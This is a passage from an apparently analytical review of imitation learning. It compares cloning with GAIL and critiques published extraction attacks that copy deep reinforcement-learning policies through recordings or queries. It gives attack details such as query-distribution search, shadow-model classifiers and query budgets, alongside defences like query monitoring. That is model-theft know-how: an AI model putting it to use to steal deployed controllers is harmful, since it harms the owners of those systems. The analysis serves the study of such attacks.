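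They also bound the error from having only m recorded pairs. The main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for GAIL and 1/m for cloning, though the cloning rate holds only if the target and the copy are deterministic and the copier's network can represent the target exactly. Cutting that term tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many pairs with GAIL but only 10 times as many with cloning. GAIL's bound also requires that some weighted sum of the available discriminators equals the true reward. A richer set of discriminators makes this easier to satisfy but also makes overfitting easier.

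In experiments on three MuJoCo tasks, each method learned from three trajectories from trained policies. Behavioural cloning fell behind GAIL as the discount factor increased, but it was competitive when it had many trajectories.

### The case for cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the loss from cloning need not grow with the square of the episode length. They consider the share of episodes in which the copy and the target disagree at least once, rather than the error rate per step. The copy loses no return in an episode without a disagreement and at most R, the largest possible return, in an episode with one, so its expected loss is at most R times this share. The copy and the target pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the share is the same whichever of them is in control.

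A copier can use whole recorded episodes to test directly how often a candidate policy departs from the target. Suppose the copier is choosing among a million candidates and wants to rule out any that would depart from the target in more than 1% of episodes. The chance that one such candidate agrees with all of 1,700 recorded episodes is at most 0.99^1700, or about 4 in 100 million. The chance that any such candidate among the million does so is then at most about 4%. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of an episode.

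In general, if the target is deterministic, the loss is with probability 1 − δ at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded episodes. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals the episode length and the loss grows linearly with it. The three-state example of Xu and colleagues is still correct, because it holds the error rate per step fixed. Here, longer episodes also contain more recorded steps, which brings the error rate down.

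The result assumes that the copier uses ordinary log-loss training, which raises the probability of the recorded actions, and a network that can represent the target. It also assumes that the policy is the same at every step, or at least shares its weights across steps. Cloning a DQN policy into a network of the same design more or less satisfies these conditions. PPO and A2C policies sample their actions, and for such targets Foster and colleagues prove only that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings, so cutting it tenfold can take 100 times as many recordings. They also show that no imitation method can beat this rate on every task with such a target, even if it can query the target.

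These bounds describe how the loss scales, but they are far too loose to predict how many recordings a copy needs. The CartPole network has roughly 10,800 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, log |Π| is about 240,000, and the bound is uninformative below 1.9 million episodes. Ho and Ermon's cloned policies, however, reached 94% of the target's return with only seven episodes.

Foster and colleagues' experiments are closer to what a copier would do. They trained a Walker2d policy with PPO, made it deterministic by always taking its average action, and cloned it into a network of the same design with fresh weights. They rescaled rewards so that the original policy's return stayed the same at every episode length. The copy's shortfall in return didn't grow with episode length, and on the Atari game Beam Rider it shrank slightly. It grew on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where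 longer sequences call for a more complex policy.

None of this shows that cloning beats GAIL. Foster and colleagues compared cloning with methods such as DAgger, which query the target for its action in states the copy has reached. They note that other work has found a weaker dependence on episode length for learners that, like GAIL, can practise but can't query the target.

### When the conditions fail

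If the copier's network can't represent the target policy, some error remains at every step no matter how many recordings it learns from, and the loss can again grow with the square of the episode length. A copier who films a robot but can't read its joint sensors has this problem. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied imitation in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, and found that cloning's shortfall depended strongly on episode length. It suggests that this inability to represent the target, more than a shortage of recordings, may be the fundamental cause of compounding error.

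When actions are continuous, such as motor forces, a copy will never match the target's outputs exactly, so it is slightly off at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes a separate line of research that handles this by assuming the system is stable enough that small deviations don't grow. The paper itself rounds the actions to a finite set of values and controls the rounding error.

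Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, objected to measuring the data needed in whole episodes. They proved that querying the target can beat cloning if the measure is instead the number of states in which the learner sees the target's action. Suppose one query counts as C recorded state-action pairs, and a single wrong action lowers the return by at most μ if the target takes over afterwards. Querying then has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, where R is the maximum return of an episode. For a 1,000-step task with a reward of up to 1 per step, where any one mistake lowers the return by at most 10, that means C is well below 100.

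The experiments used four MuJoCo tasks with 1,000-step episodes and pretrained deterministic policies as targets. With half as many labelled states, the method matched or beat cloning on several tasks, though the gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper. The method needs access to the environment as well as queries to the target, because the states come from the copy's own rollouts.

Noise in the target's actions can also increase the number of recordings that cloning needs. If the target takes a random action on 1% of steps, only about one in 23,000 episodes of 1,000 steps is free of noise. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of recordings needed to match the noise-free policy can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. If the learner can query the noisy target in states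 that the copy reaches, the number grows at most roughly with the square of the length. This matters for accuracy extraction, where the copier wants something better than the recorded behaviour. A copier who wants fidelity is trying to reproduce the noisy policy itself, so doesn't need to remove the noise. GAIL doesn't remove it, because it matches the occupancy measure of the noisy policy.

### Reducing the practice

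*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) gives bounds on both the recordings and the practice a copy needs. Its method, MB-AIL, keeps GAIL's adversarial reward but uses the copy's practice to learn a model of the environment, then plans in that model. The paper compares MB-AIL with cloning and GAIL using 64 recorded trajectories per task.

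| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3,609 | 4,637 | 5,885 |
| Cloning | 2,857 | 2,697 | 343 |
| GAIL | 3,212 | 3,777 | 1,614 |
| MB-AIL | 3,451 | 4,170 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL reached its best performance after about 60,000 steps of practice on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon trained GAIL for hundreds of times as many steps, although it may not have needed them all. GAIL did much worse on Humanoid in this table than in Ho and Ermon's experiments, where it matched the target with 80 trajectories. Less practice or less tuning could explain this, so the table is better evidence that MB-AIL works than that GAIL fails.

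### Human and machine demonstrations

Most of these experiments copied trained policies, and their results don't reliably apply to human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues compared human and machine-generated demonstrations on their door and hammer tasks. With human demonstrations, the discriminator needed more regularisation and did better with fewer units, a lower learning rate and only states as input. With most machine-generated demonstrations, it helped to include the actions. The best reward formula was −log(1 − D) for human demonstrations and the AIRL form for machine-generated ones.

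They suggest several reasons. People pause to think, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. A person's next action can also depend on more than the current state. The people in these recordings decided when the task was finished, while the copy's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the copy may have been unable to match them exactly. The divergence that −log(1 − D) minimises puts a finite penalty on such mismatches, whereas the AIRL form's penalty can be infinite.

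Orsini and colleagues concluded that researchers who test only on machine-generated recordings may end up with algorithms that work badly on human ones. This is good news for someone copying a trained policy, because the usual benchmarks test exactly that task. A trained network also fits the theory's assumptions much better than a person does. It usually chooses its action from the current observation alone, and another network of the same design can represent its policy exactly. But the evidence covers only two tasks, and a deployed system may combine a network with hand-written rules or a memory of earlier steps.

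Advice from robotics can make copying a trained policy look harder than it is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that human demonstrations may contain errors and mix different operators' styles, which is less of a concern with recordings of a single network. It also warns that a low prediction error on held-back recordings doesn't guarantee that a cloned policy can do the task, and this applies whether the recordings come from humans or a network. The survey recommends running the policy on the full task, which a copier without access to the environment can't do.

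### When a copier would choose cloning

GAIL requires access to the environment or a good simulator. When either is available, the choice between GAIL and cloning depends on whether recordings or practice are easier to get. On Hopper, cloning with 25 trajectories reached 95% of the target's return, while GAIL matched the target with 4 trajectories and 25 million steps of practice. On a machine running at 50 steps per second, the extra 21 trajectories would take seven minutes to record if each came from a 1,000-step episode, while the practice would take almost six days. Practice is quick in a fast simulator, but on a real machine it would usually be easier to record the target for longer.

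The published comparisons may also understate how well cloning does per recorded episode. To make the tasks harder, Orsini and colleagues followed earlier work, including Ho and Ermon's, in keeping only every 20th state-action pair. Someone copying a policy has no reason to discard 95% of a recorded episode. Keeping every pair should help cloning somewhat, though less than 20 times as many independent pairs would, because neighbouring steps are similar.

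Cloning has a further advantage when the target is deterministic and the environment is random. It only has to match the target's actions, while an adversarial method has to estimate how often the target visits each state, which varies with the environment's randomness. In Li and colleagues' bounds, the number of recordings needed to reduce the error to ε in this case is proportional to 1/ε for cloning and 1/ε² for MB-AIL. The adversarial method needs fewer recordings when the set of plausible rewards is much simpler than the set of plausible policies. A copier who already knows the reward needs no recordings to match the target's performance.

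Li and colleagues offer evidence that rewards are usually simpler than policies. They report that on Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the return, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced the return from 4,170 to 705. Orsini and colleagues found that policy network size made little difference, so Li and colleagues' result may be specific to MB-AIL.

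Cloning aims at fidelity more directly than adversarial imitation does. In the two-state task, where the target leaves s1 with probability 0.8, 100 recorded episodes contain about 125 visits to s1. The share of those visits in which the target left s1 estimates that probability to within about 0.04, without practice or a discriminator. Foster and colleagues' analysis supports this more generally. Whether the target is random or deterministic, the distribution of the cloned policy's whole trajectories approaches the target's as recordings accumulate, provided the network can represent the target.

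Unlimited queries would remove most of the reason to use GAIL. With a method like DAgger, the copier could add the target's answers to the training data, so the data would cover the states that the copier's mistakes lead to. Queries can also reveal what the target would do in states it avoids. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two possible targets that behave differently in a state neither of them ever visits. A copier can identify the target within a few episodes by going to that state and querying it, but may need many more episodes if it only watches.

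## The extraction attack built on GAIL

In Chen and colleagues' GAIL-based attack, the copier guesses the target's training algorithm before starting to imitate the target. They present a theorem meant to justify this procedure and report experiments on two games.

### What the copier knows

The target runs inside a product, such as a robot or a game-playing program. The copier can put the robot in various places, or start the game in various situations, and record the states and the target's actions. The copier doesn't know the network's structure, weights, training settings or training algorithm, and sees only the chosen action. The copier therefore has less information about each decision than in many attacks on supervised models, which use the model's confidence in each possible answer.

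As the first section explained, the procedure also relies on rewards, which aren't part of this threat model.

### The theorem

Let s_1, …, s_T be a sequence of states, and let a*_i and a_i be the actions that the target and the copy choose in s_i. An attack is a (δ, ξ)-extraction if, for every sequence of states,

|E[Σ r(s_i, a*_i)] − E[Σ r(s_i, a_i)]| ≤ δ

E[d({a*_i}, {a_i})] ≤ ξ

where r is the reward and d is a distance between action distributions. The first condition is accuracy and the second is fidelity. An imitation algorithm has error ε if the policies it learns satisfy the second condition with ε in place of ξ.

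Suppose the copier has an imitation algorithm with error ε_δ, and let t be the expected number of steps at which the copy's action differs from the target's. Chen and colleagues state that the copier can then carry out a (δ, ξ)-extraction if

1. the extraction attack and the imitation algorithm search the same *hypothesis class*, meaning the same set of candidate policies,
2. the most reward that the copy can collect on t actions is less than δ, and
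3. ξ ≤ ε_δ.

In the proof, the copier feeds random sequences of states to the target, records its actions and trains a copy on them, repeating this until the copy is good enough. Fidelity follows from the imitation algorithm's guarantee. Accuracy follows because the two policies earn the same reward wherever they choose the same action, so their total rewards can differ only on the t steps where they disagree. The second condition keeps that difference below δ.

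The fidelity half assumes its own conclusion: a copier with an algorithm that reproduces the target's actions can reproduce the target's actions. (The third condition is also the wrong way round. The algorithm guarantees a distance of at most ε_δ, so the attack meets its tolerance if ε_δ ≤ ξ. The experiments set the two equal, so the slip does no harm there.)

Chen and colleagues write that GAIL "can be easily converted" into such an algorithm, but don't show how. Their definition requires a small distance on every sequence of states, including states that the target never visits, and recordings of the target don't constrain the copy there. GAIL minimises a divergence between occupancy measures, and this can be small even when the copy's actions in visited states differ from the target's, as in the two-state example. The paper describes training GAIL until that divergence falls below ε_δ,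 which wouldn't guarantee that the actions are close. In the experiments, training instead stopped after 100 iterations.

### Fixed sequences of states

The accuracy half is more substantive, but it compares the two policies on the same sequence of states, as if the copy's actions had no effect on later states. In CartPole, every push earns a reward of 1, so the two policies' summed rewards are always equal on a fixed sequence. A policy that always pushed the opposite way to the target would therefore satisfy the accuracy condition with δ = 0, even though it would drop the pole almost at once in a real run.

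This leaves out compounding error, the main difficulty in copying a policy. The previous section described a copy that makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps and never recovers from it. Over a 100-step episode, it disagrees with the target 0.1 times on average, so the theorem would bound its loss at little more than 0.1, but its expected loss is about 5.

For deterministic policies, the argument of Foster and colleagues gives a correct version of the bound. If t counts disagreements along the target's own trajectories, the chance that the two policies ever disagree during an episode is at most t, so the loss is at most t times the largest possible episode return, which is 10 in this example. The theorem's bound uses the single-step reward instead, so it can be too small by a factor of up to the episode's length.

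For policies that sample their actions, as PPO and A2C policies do, t is the wrong quantity. In the two-state task, the target moves with probability 0.8. A perfect copy samples independently with the same probabilities, so it picks a different action from the target on 32% of visits to s1. The second condition can therefore fail even for a perfect copy.

The proof also requires that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, the gap at one step can exceed the largest reward. Pong, the other game in the experiments, does not meet this condition because losing a point gives a reward of −1.

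### Hypothesis class and training algorithm

Chen and colleagues conclude from the first condition that the copier must use the training algorithm that produced the target, which is the reason for the attack's first stage. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the hypothesis class is the set of policies the copier could end up with, and that set depends on the network's design and how it turns outputs into actions. The training algorithm affects which of those policies the copier finds.

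The paper's experiments illustrate the difference. They cover five algorithm families: DQN, PPO, A2C and two relatives of A2C, called ACER and ACKTR. ACER also learns from stored experience, while ACKTR uses a different method to choose the size and direction of its updates. In CartPole, the default networks for PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR all have two hidden layers of 64 units and output action probabilities. These four algorithms share one hypothesis class, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them over another.

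DQN is an exception, because a DQN generator is deterministic and can't reproduce a policy that samples its actions. A PPO generator can get arbitrarily close to a deterministic policy by pushing one action's probability towards 1. The theorem's condition would therefore justify finding out whether the target samples its actions, which is much easier than telling five algorithms apart.

Matching the target's algorithm could still help in practice. Two algorithms may tend towards different solutions even when they search the same set of policies, so a generator that uses the target's algorithm might find the target's solution more easily, but only experiments can show whether it does.

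### Guessing the algorithm from the actions

To build the classifier, the copier trains many policies, called *shadow models*, in the target's environment. Chen and colleagues trained policies with each of the five algorithms from different random seeds, and kept 50 per algorithm whose returns exceeded a threshold. They ran each of the 250 models 50 times, which gave 12,500 sequences of actions, each labelled with the algorithm used to train the model. They did this separately for CartPole and Pong.

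Each sequence contains 200 actions. That is a complete episode in the older version of CartPole but only a small part of a game of Pong, which can last 10,000 actions. The classifier receives the actions without the states, so its whole input in CartPole is a sequence of 200 lefts and rights.

The classifier is a recurrent network, which processes the actions one at a time and retains information about earlier ones. On CartPole it identified the right family 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An ordinary feedforward network was correct 60% of the time. Two older methods, support vector machines and random forests, were correct about 45% of the time. Sequences of 200 actions worked better than sequences of 50 or 100.

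The table gives the recurrent network's accuracy for each family. The last four columns are for CartPole targets whose settings differed from those of the shadow models.

| Target's family | CartPole | Pong | Learning rate +50% | Learning rate −20% | Twice the training | Extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 82% | 68% | 73% | 86% | 71% | 72% |
| PPO | 99% | 86% | 98% | 91% | 83% | 65% |
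| ACER | 54% | 99% | 58% | 52% | 71% | 59% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 93% | 86% | 91% | 87% | 66% |
| DQN | 95% | 100% | 80% | 72% | 88% | 96% |
| Average | 82.4% | 89.2% | 79% | 78.4% | 80% | 71.6% |

Most of the classifier's errors were between closely related algorithms. In CartPole, it labelled 28% of ACER sequences as A2C and 19% as ACKTR. In Pong, it labelled 31% of A2C sequences as ACKTR. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher average accuracy in Pong to its six possible actions, which carry more information than CartPole's two. That is plausible, although the classifier identified A2C and PPO less accurately in Pong than in CartPole.

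The classifier's test was flawed because it split the sequences at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, instead of splitting them by model. A typical model would have supplied about 40 sequences to the training set and 10 to the test set. The classifier could therefore have done well by learning to recognise individual models, and that ability would be useless against a target it had never seen.

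The tests with altered settings partly answer this, because they used newly trained models. If the classifier had mainly memorised individual models, its accuracy should have collapsed, but with a different learning rate or more training it fell only to about 80%. Adding a layer lowered accuracy more, from 99% to 65% for PPO. A real copier doesn't know how many layers the target has, so 71.6% is probably a better guide than 82.4%. Even 71.6% may be optimistic, because the shadow models all came from one library, OpenAI Baselines, with its default settings. The classifier could partly be detecting how that library sets up PPO.

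A copier can also record the target several times and take the most common answer. If the errors were independent, 50 recordings of an ACER policy in CartPole would give the right answer roughly 98% of the time, compared with 54% for a single recording. But the errors may well depend on the model. If some ACER policies behave like typical A2C policies, all 50 recordings of such a policy will give the same wrong answer. An attacker with one particular target needs to know the accuracy per model, but Chen and colleagues report it only per sequence.

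LIME, a method that alters parts of an input to see which affect the output, was used to investigate what the classifier had learned. On 200 Pong sequences, early "up" moves mattered most for identifying A2C, early "down" moves for ACKTR and early idling for DQN. For PPO and ACER, the important actions were spread over the whole sequence. These sequences came from the classifier's training data, so some of the habits may belong to particular models and not to the algorithms.

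The classifier can only choose among the five families it was trained on, so it will assign one of them even to a target trained in some other way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for targets that combine several models and for tasks with several agents, and leave both as open problems.

### Running GAIL until the return matches

In the second stage, the copier runs GAIL with a generator from the predicted family, and reruns it until a copy's average return is at least as high as the target's.

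Chen and colleagues tested this stage only on CartPole, using only PPO and DQN generators, and repeated the imitation 30 times. The copy had a good chance of reaching a high return when the generator came from the target's family, but rarely did otherwise. They present these results as curves and don't give a success rate.

The paper's introduction claims "100% of performance accuracy" for "various tasks and algorithms". This figure is largely due to retries, because a procedure that runs until the returns match will always report a match if it ends. In the run the paper shows in detail, with PPO for both target and generator, the first attempt fell short and the second succeeded. The number of attempts a copier needs is more informative, and the paper puts it at "a couple of rounds" with very high probability.

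The evidence that the generator and target must come from the same algorithm family is weaker than it looks. The paper plots results for five families with each of its two generators, so presumably each generator stayed fixed while the target varied. If so, the A2C, ACER and ACKTR targets never had a matching generator. Any poor copies of them may just mean those targets were harder to copy. The PPO and DQN targets are more informative because each had both a matching and a non-matching generator.

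They also show one mismatched run in detail, in which a PPO generator never reached the target's return. The target is an ACER policy in the text but DQN in the figure's legend. In CartPole, ACER shares PPO's hypothesis class and DQN doesn't, so the theorem can't explain the failure if the target was ACER.

The mismatched copies' failure on CartPole is odd, because any constant positive reward is enough to learn the task. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library of imitation learning algorithms, learning a reward for CartPole comes down to "a single bit: the sign of the reward", and evaluations in environments where episodes vary in length can be deeply misleading. A PPO generator should therefore have reached a high return even with a useless discriminator. The mismatched copies must have failed because the discriminator's changing rewards disrupted their training,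 because 100 iterations were too few, or because the settings suited one pairing and not the other. None of these explanations would show that the copier needs to know the target's algorithm.

Results on harder tasks also suggest that the generator's algorithm doesn't need to match the target's. For their five walking and running tasks, Orsini and colleagues recorded only policies trained with SAC, yet SAC generators had no clear advantage over the other two off-policy algorithms. The study measured only returns, and its tasks have continuous actions, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for fidelity or for targets like DQN. But it is much larger than the CartPole experiment, and it suggests that a copier who wants accuracy can skip the first stage.

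Chen and colleagues also don't compare GAIL with behavioural cloning, which needs no shadow models, rewards or practice. Kostrikov and colleagues note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets full trajectories instead of every 20th step. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned a range of imitation algorithms in a common setup and mainly recommended considering methods that don't use adversarial training. Cloning might have copied a CartPole policy just as well with far less effort. The extraction paper doesn't report how many recordings its GAIL copies learned from, so its results can't be compared with Ho and Ermon's cloning results.

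### How closely the actions matched

The fidelity test is the best part of the study. Chen and colleagues gave the same states to two policies, sampled 100 actions from each in every state, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of actions. They compared the target with three policies:

- itself, to measure the noise from sampling,
- the GAIL copy, and
- a shadow model, trained on rewards with the same algorithm as the target.

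For PPO, the divergence between target and copy was below 0.05 in 97% of states. For DQN, the target always matched itself because its policy is deterministic, and the copy matched it in nearly all states. The shadow models often behaved very differently from the targets.

The shadow model is a good control because it had the same algorithm, kind of network and task as the target, but still chose different actions. The copy's resemblance to the target therefore can't be explained by the algorithm, or by CartPole having only one good solution. The copy must have learned to act like the target from the recordings, and a high return on CartPole could not have shown that.

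It is less clear how closely the copies resembled the target. The paper's formula omits the usual factor of one half. Assuming natural logarithms, it gives a divergence of 0.047 between a target that pushes left 50% of the time and a copy that pushes left 71% of the time, so the two would count as a match under the 0.05 threshold. Sampling noise doesn't require a threshold that loose. With 100 samples from each policy, two identical policies that push left half the time would show a divergence of about 0.005 on average. The copies may have been much closer to the target than 0.05, and the paper's plots show the copy's curve rising almost as steeply as the target's, but meeting the threshold doesn't show how close they were.

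The paper's introduction calls this result "97% of behavior fidelity". This is the share of states in which the divergence between the policies was below the threshold, not the share of actions on which they agree. The other 3% amounts to six steps in a 200-step episode. Whether those steps matter depends on when they occur, for example whether the pole is close to falling.

The result also depends on which states the test used, which the paper doesn't specify. If they came from ordinary runs of a good policy, the result provides little evidence about states in which the pole is about to fall.

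More seriously, the test omits mismatched copies. Chen and colleagues write that imitation with a different algorithm "can hardly recover the model with high fidelity", and say that their evaluation will show this. But the evaluation compares only the returns of mismatched copies, not their actions. They therefore didn't test the main argument for guessing the algorithm first, which is that it improves fidelity.

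A real copier couldn't run this test, because it requires putting the target in exactly the same state 100 times. With only the access the threat model allows, the copier would have to set some recordings aside and check how well the copy predicts the actions in them.

### Whether the copier needed the target

Anyone who can carry out this attack as described can also train a policy without it. The attacker has the environment, can measure returns, and has already trained 250 policies that do the task well to build the classifier. An attacker who only wants a policy that performs well therefore has one before the copying begins.

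The extra training takes little computation in CartPole and Pong, but it would take a lot on a harder task. Ho and Ermon's walking humanoid took about 75 million simulated steps to train, so 250 shadow models would need about 19 billion. Chen and colleagues point out that this training is needed only once, because the copier can reuse the classifier on any number of targets. This holds only for targets in the same environment. They also estimate that the imitation stage adds about as much computation as training a new policy from scratch.

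The paper suggests saving time by starting GAIL from a shadow model of the right family instead of from random weights. The shadow model already balances the pole, so the copy wouldn't have to learn the task from scratch. But this wouldn't bring the copy much closer to the target's particular choices, since the paper's own test shows that shadow models and targets behave quite differently.

Copying therefore adds fidelity to the target's behaviour. A copier might want this fidelity in order to find inputs that make the target fail, and Chen and colleagues use their copies this way in one case study. In another, they copy policies that carry ownership marks and find that the copies don't keep the marks. Neither use requires a copy that earns a higher return than the copier's own policies.

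Stealing a policy's performance would be a real threat where outsiders can't work out the reward, as may be true of a commercial driving policy. GAIL doesn't need rewards, so the attack could in principle work there, but the copier couldn't select shadow models by their returns or use the target's return to decide when to stop. A simple test would hide the rewards of a harder task from the copier and use them only to score the finished copy. Chen and colleagues expect the method to extend to robot navigation and motion control, but they didn't try it on either.

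### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack or a test of the full two-stage procedure on a harder task. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that the study "theoretically demonstrates" the equivalence between extraction and imitation, but does not mention the fixed sequences of states or the assumption that a good imitation algorithm already exists.

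Research on two-player games comes closest to a test on harder tasks. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) used an extended version of GAIL to imitate a fixed, pretrained opponent in four simulated contests, including humanoid sumo wrestling and a game in which one player tries to get past the other. The simulated bodies have many joints and continuous actions, so the policies are far more complex than any in CartPole. The copier trains its own policy to beat the opponent, and the imitation helps that policy anticipate what the opponent will do in situations that haven't come up yet.

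In this setting, unlike in the CartPole experiments, the states the opponent visits depend on how the other player behaves, and that player keeps changing as it learns. Old recordings may therefore describe situations that no longer arise. Bui and colleagues prove that the opponent's expected return stabilizes as the other player's policy does, but their bound on the change in return is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is smaller than the opponent's largest expected return only if the old and new versions of the other player are almost identical, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence below about 0.00007 in every state.

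They also observe that GAIL usually needs many recordings of the opponent, and that few are available early in training. To compensate, they reward the imitation both for resembling the opponent and for reducing the other player's reward. Their method beat earlier ones on the share of games won or drawn. It isn't fidelity extraction, however, because the second reward is designed to make the imitation a tougher player than the original. The results show that a GAIL-based imitation of a complex policy can be useful to an attacker, but not how closely GAIL can reproduce such a policy when that is the goal.

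Research on stealing policies has since moved towards attackers with less access. *Stealthy Imitation* (2024) presents an attack for someone who can query the target policy but has no access to its environment and doesn't know what range of inputs the policy expects. Such an attacker can't use GAIL, because GAIL needs an environment in which to run its generator.

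## Copying without the environment or without full observations

A copier who has no environment to practise in, or no record of the target's actions, usually has to query the target or infer its actions from their effects.

### Queries in place of an environment

Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz developed the query-based attack in *Stealthy Imitation*. They write that GAIL works from collected data and "does not need further access to the environment". The claim about the environment is wrong, because Ho and Ermon's algorithm runs the current copy in the environment at the start of every cycle. Zhuang and colleagues may have meant that GAIL needs no further contact with the target, which is true. Their error understates the advantage of their own attack, which needs neither an environment nor recordings.

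They attack controllers that accept a list of numbers and return an action, for example over a network. The copier doesn't know what the numbers stand for. One input might be a joint angle that stays between −1 and 1, and another a pressure in the thousands. (They leave out policies that take images, because the range of pixel values is common knowledge.)

Cloning such a policy is fairly easy for someone who knows which states it usually receives. Zhuang and colleagues roughly approximated those states with a separate normal distribution for each input. They drew queries from these distributions, and the policy's outputs were enough to train a good clone. The attack therefore consists mostly of searching for the right distributions.

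The search relies on a hypothesis that a policy is hardest to imitate in the states it was trained on. In familiar states, the target's actions depend on the state in complicated ways. Far outside them, the network has had no training and tends to do something simple, such as driving a motor to its limit whatever the input. The copier therefore looks for the region where a clone does worst, by repeating these steps:

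1. Draw states from the current bell curves, which start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, and ask the target for its action in each.
2. Train a clone on the answers.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the target's actions from the clone's.
4. Weight each queried state by −log(1 − D), and use the weighted mean and standard deviation of the states as the next bell curves.

Step 4 uses GAIL's reward formula as a weight to move the queries, rather than as a reward to train the policy. For example, suppose the copier has queried the values −1, 0 and 1 for a single input. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the first two and 0.8 for the third, the weights are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.61. The mean of the queries then moves from 0 to 0.31, towards the value where the discriminator most easily distinguished the clone from the target. Weighting states directly by the clone's error also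 works, but it moved the queries towards the target's usual states less efficiently.

In each round, the copier also trains a new clone on 100,000 queries and measures the clone's error on answers held back from training. At the end, the copier returns to the round with the highest error and uses the remaining queries, about a million, to train the final copy there.

To test the hypothesis, Zhuang and colleagues built 600 sets of bell curves whose means were up to four standard deviations from the true ones. They trained a clone on queries from each set and compared its error with the set's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. The rank correlation was −0.84 on Hopper, −0.81 on HalfCheetah and −0.78 on Walker2D, so clones tended to make larger errors when the queries were closer to the target's usual states. This supports the hypothesis only for errors in the means, because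 every set had the correct standard deviations, while a real copier starts with both the means and the standard deviations wrong.

### How well the query attack works

The first three tasks below are in MuJoCo, and the other three use a simulated Franka Panda robot arm. Returns are percentages of the target's, averaged over five runs. For the arm tasks, 0% is the lowest possible return.

| Task | Divergence at start | Divergence after 50 million queries | Return after 10 million | Return after 50 million |
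|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.7 | 0.5 | 96% | 97% |
| Walker2D | 3.9 | 0.7 | 97% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 19.6 | 4.7 | 40% | 64% |
| Reach | 4.5 | 2.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Pick and place | 4.5 | 2.5 | 70% | 41% |
| Slide | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3% | 21% |

On Hopper, the attack reached 97% of the target's return after 5 million queries. The best alternative, drawing random queries with a standard deviation of 10, reached 70% with the same number of queries, then fell below 25% with more queries. Zhuang and colleagues also adapted a method for stealing image classifiers, which searches for inputs where the clone and the target disagree. It failed because there are so many such inputs near the starting point that the search never moved to other regions.

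HalfCheetah was harder. The run in the main results reached 47% after 50 million queries, below the five-run average of 64%. Its final queries were still far from the states that the target normally visits, which helps explain the result. The remaining divergence was 4.7, slightly more than the 4.5 produced by moving every mean by three standard deviations.

An attacker who doesn't know those states needs far more data. Ho and Ermon's cloned Hopper policy reached 95% of its target's return with about 1,250 recorded state-action pairs. The query attack used roughly 4,000 times as much data for a similar result, though the comparison is rough because the two targets were trained with different algorithms. A controller that answers 50 queries per second would take 28 hours to answer 5 million, and nearly 12 days to answer 50 million. An owner who monitors queries would have plenty of time to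 notice the attack, and could also answer out-of-range queries with random actions.

The experiments were easier than the attack they represent, partly because the clones used the target's architecture, which the copier supposedly doesn't know. When the clones used other architectures, the search for the bell curves went about as well, but the final returns varied more.

The robot-arm experiments also gave the copier information that an outsider wouldn't have. The usual starting curves happened to be close to the truth, which left little to improve. Zhuang and colleagues therefore started from the true distribution with every mean moved by three standard deviations, so the copier had the correct standard deviations. However, they downloaded the target policies, which independent contributors had trained with a different algorithm. This makes it less likely that the attack depends on how Zhuang's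 team trains its own policies.

More queries didn't always help. On the pick-and-place task, the return fell from 70% to 41% as the query budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, although the estimated distribution stayed the same. Reserving 3 million queries for the final copy instead of 1 million raised the return to about 80%.

The sliding task is the most informative failure because the copier found the target's usual states more accurately than on the other two arm tasks but still got the worst return. The arm pushes an object at the start of the episode and then waits for it to slide to its destination. Suppose the push takes 5 steps out of 50. Then nine tenths of the target's usual states are waiting states, where its actions make no difference, and a clone can get the push wrong and still have a low average error. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.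 GAIL has the same difficulty with a robot that chooses a door once per shift. A copier who knew the task could send more queries about the first few steps, but this copier doesn't know what any of the inputs mean.

All these results measure accuracy. The paper doesn't report how often the copy's actions matched the target's in states that the target normally meets.

Someone copying a policy may have recordings of its behaviour but no way to query it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) considers an attacker in this position, who trains a stand-in for a robot's controller from prerecorded demonstrations, along with models of how the robot moves and of its safety limits.

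### Recordings without actions

Someone who films a robot sees how it moves but not the commands sent to its motors. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to this case by giving the discriminator a state and the state that follows it, in place of a state and an action. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. So does most of the theory, with the occupancy measure replaced by one for transitions:

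ρ(s, s′) = Σ_a ρ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

The discriminator needs two consecutive states because a single state may not show the direction of movement. A robot circling a track clockwise visits the same positions as one circling it anticlockwise, and only consecutive positions show the difference.

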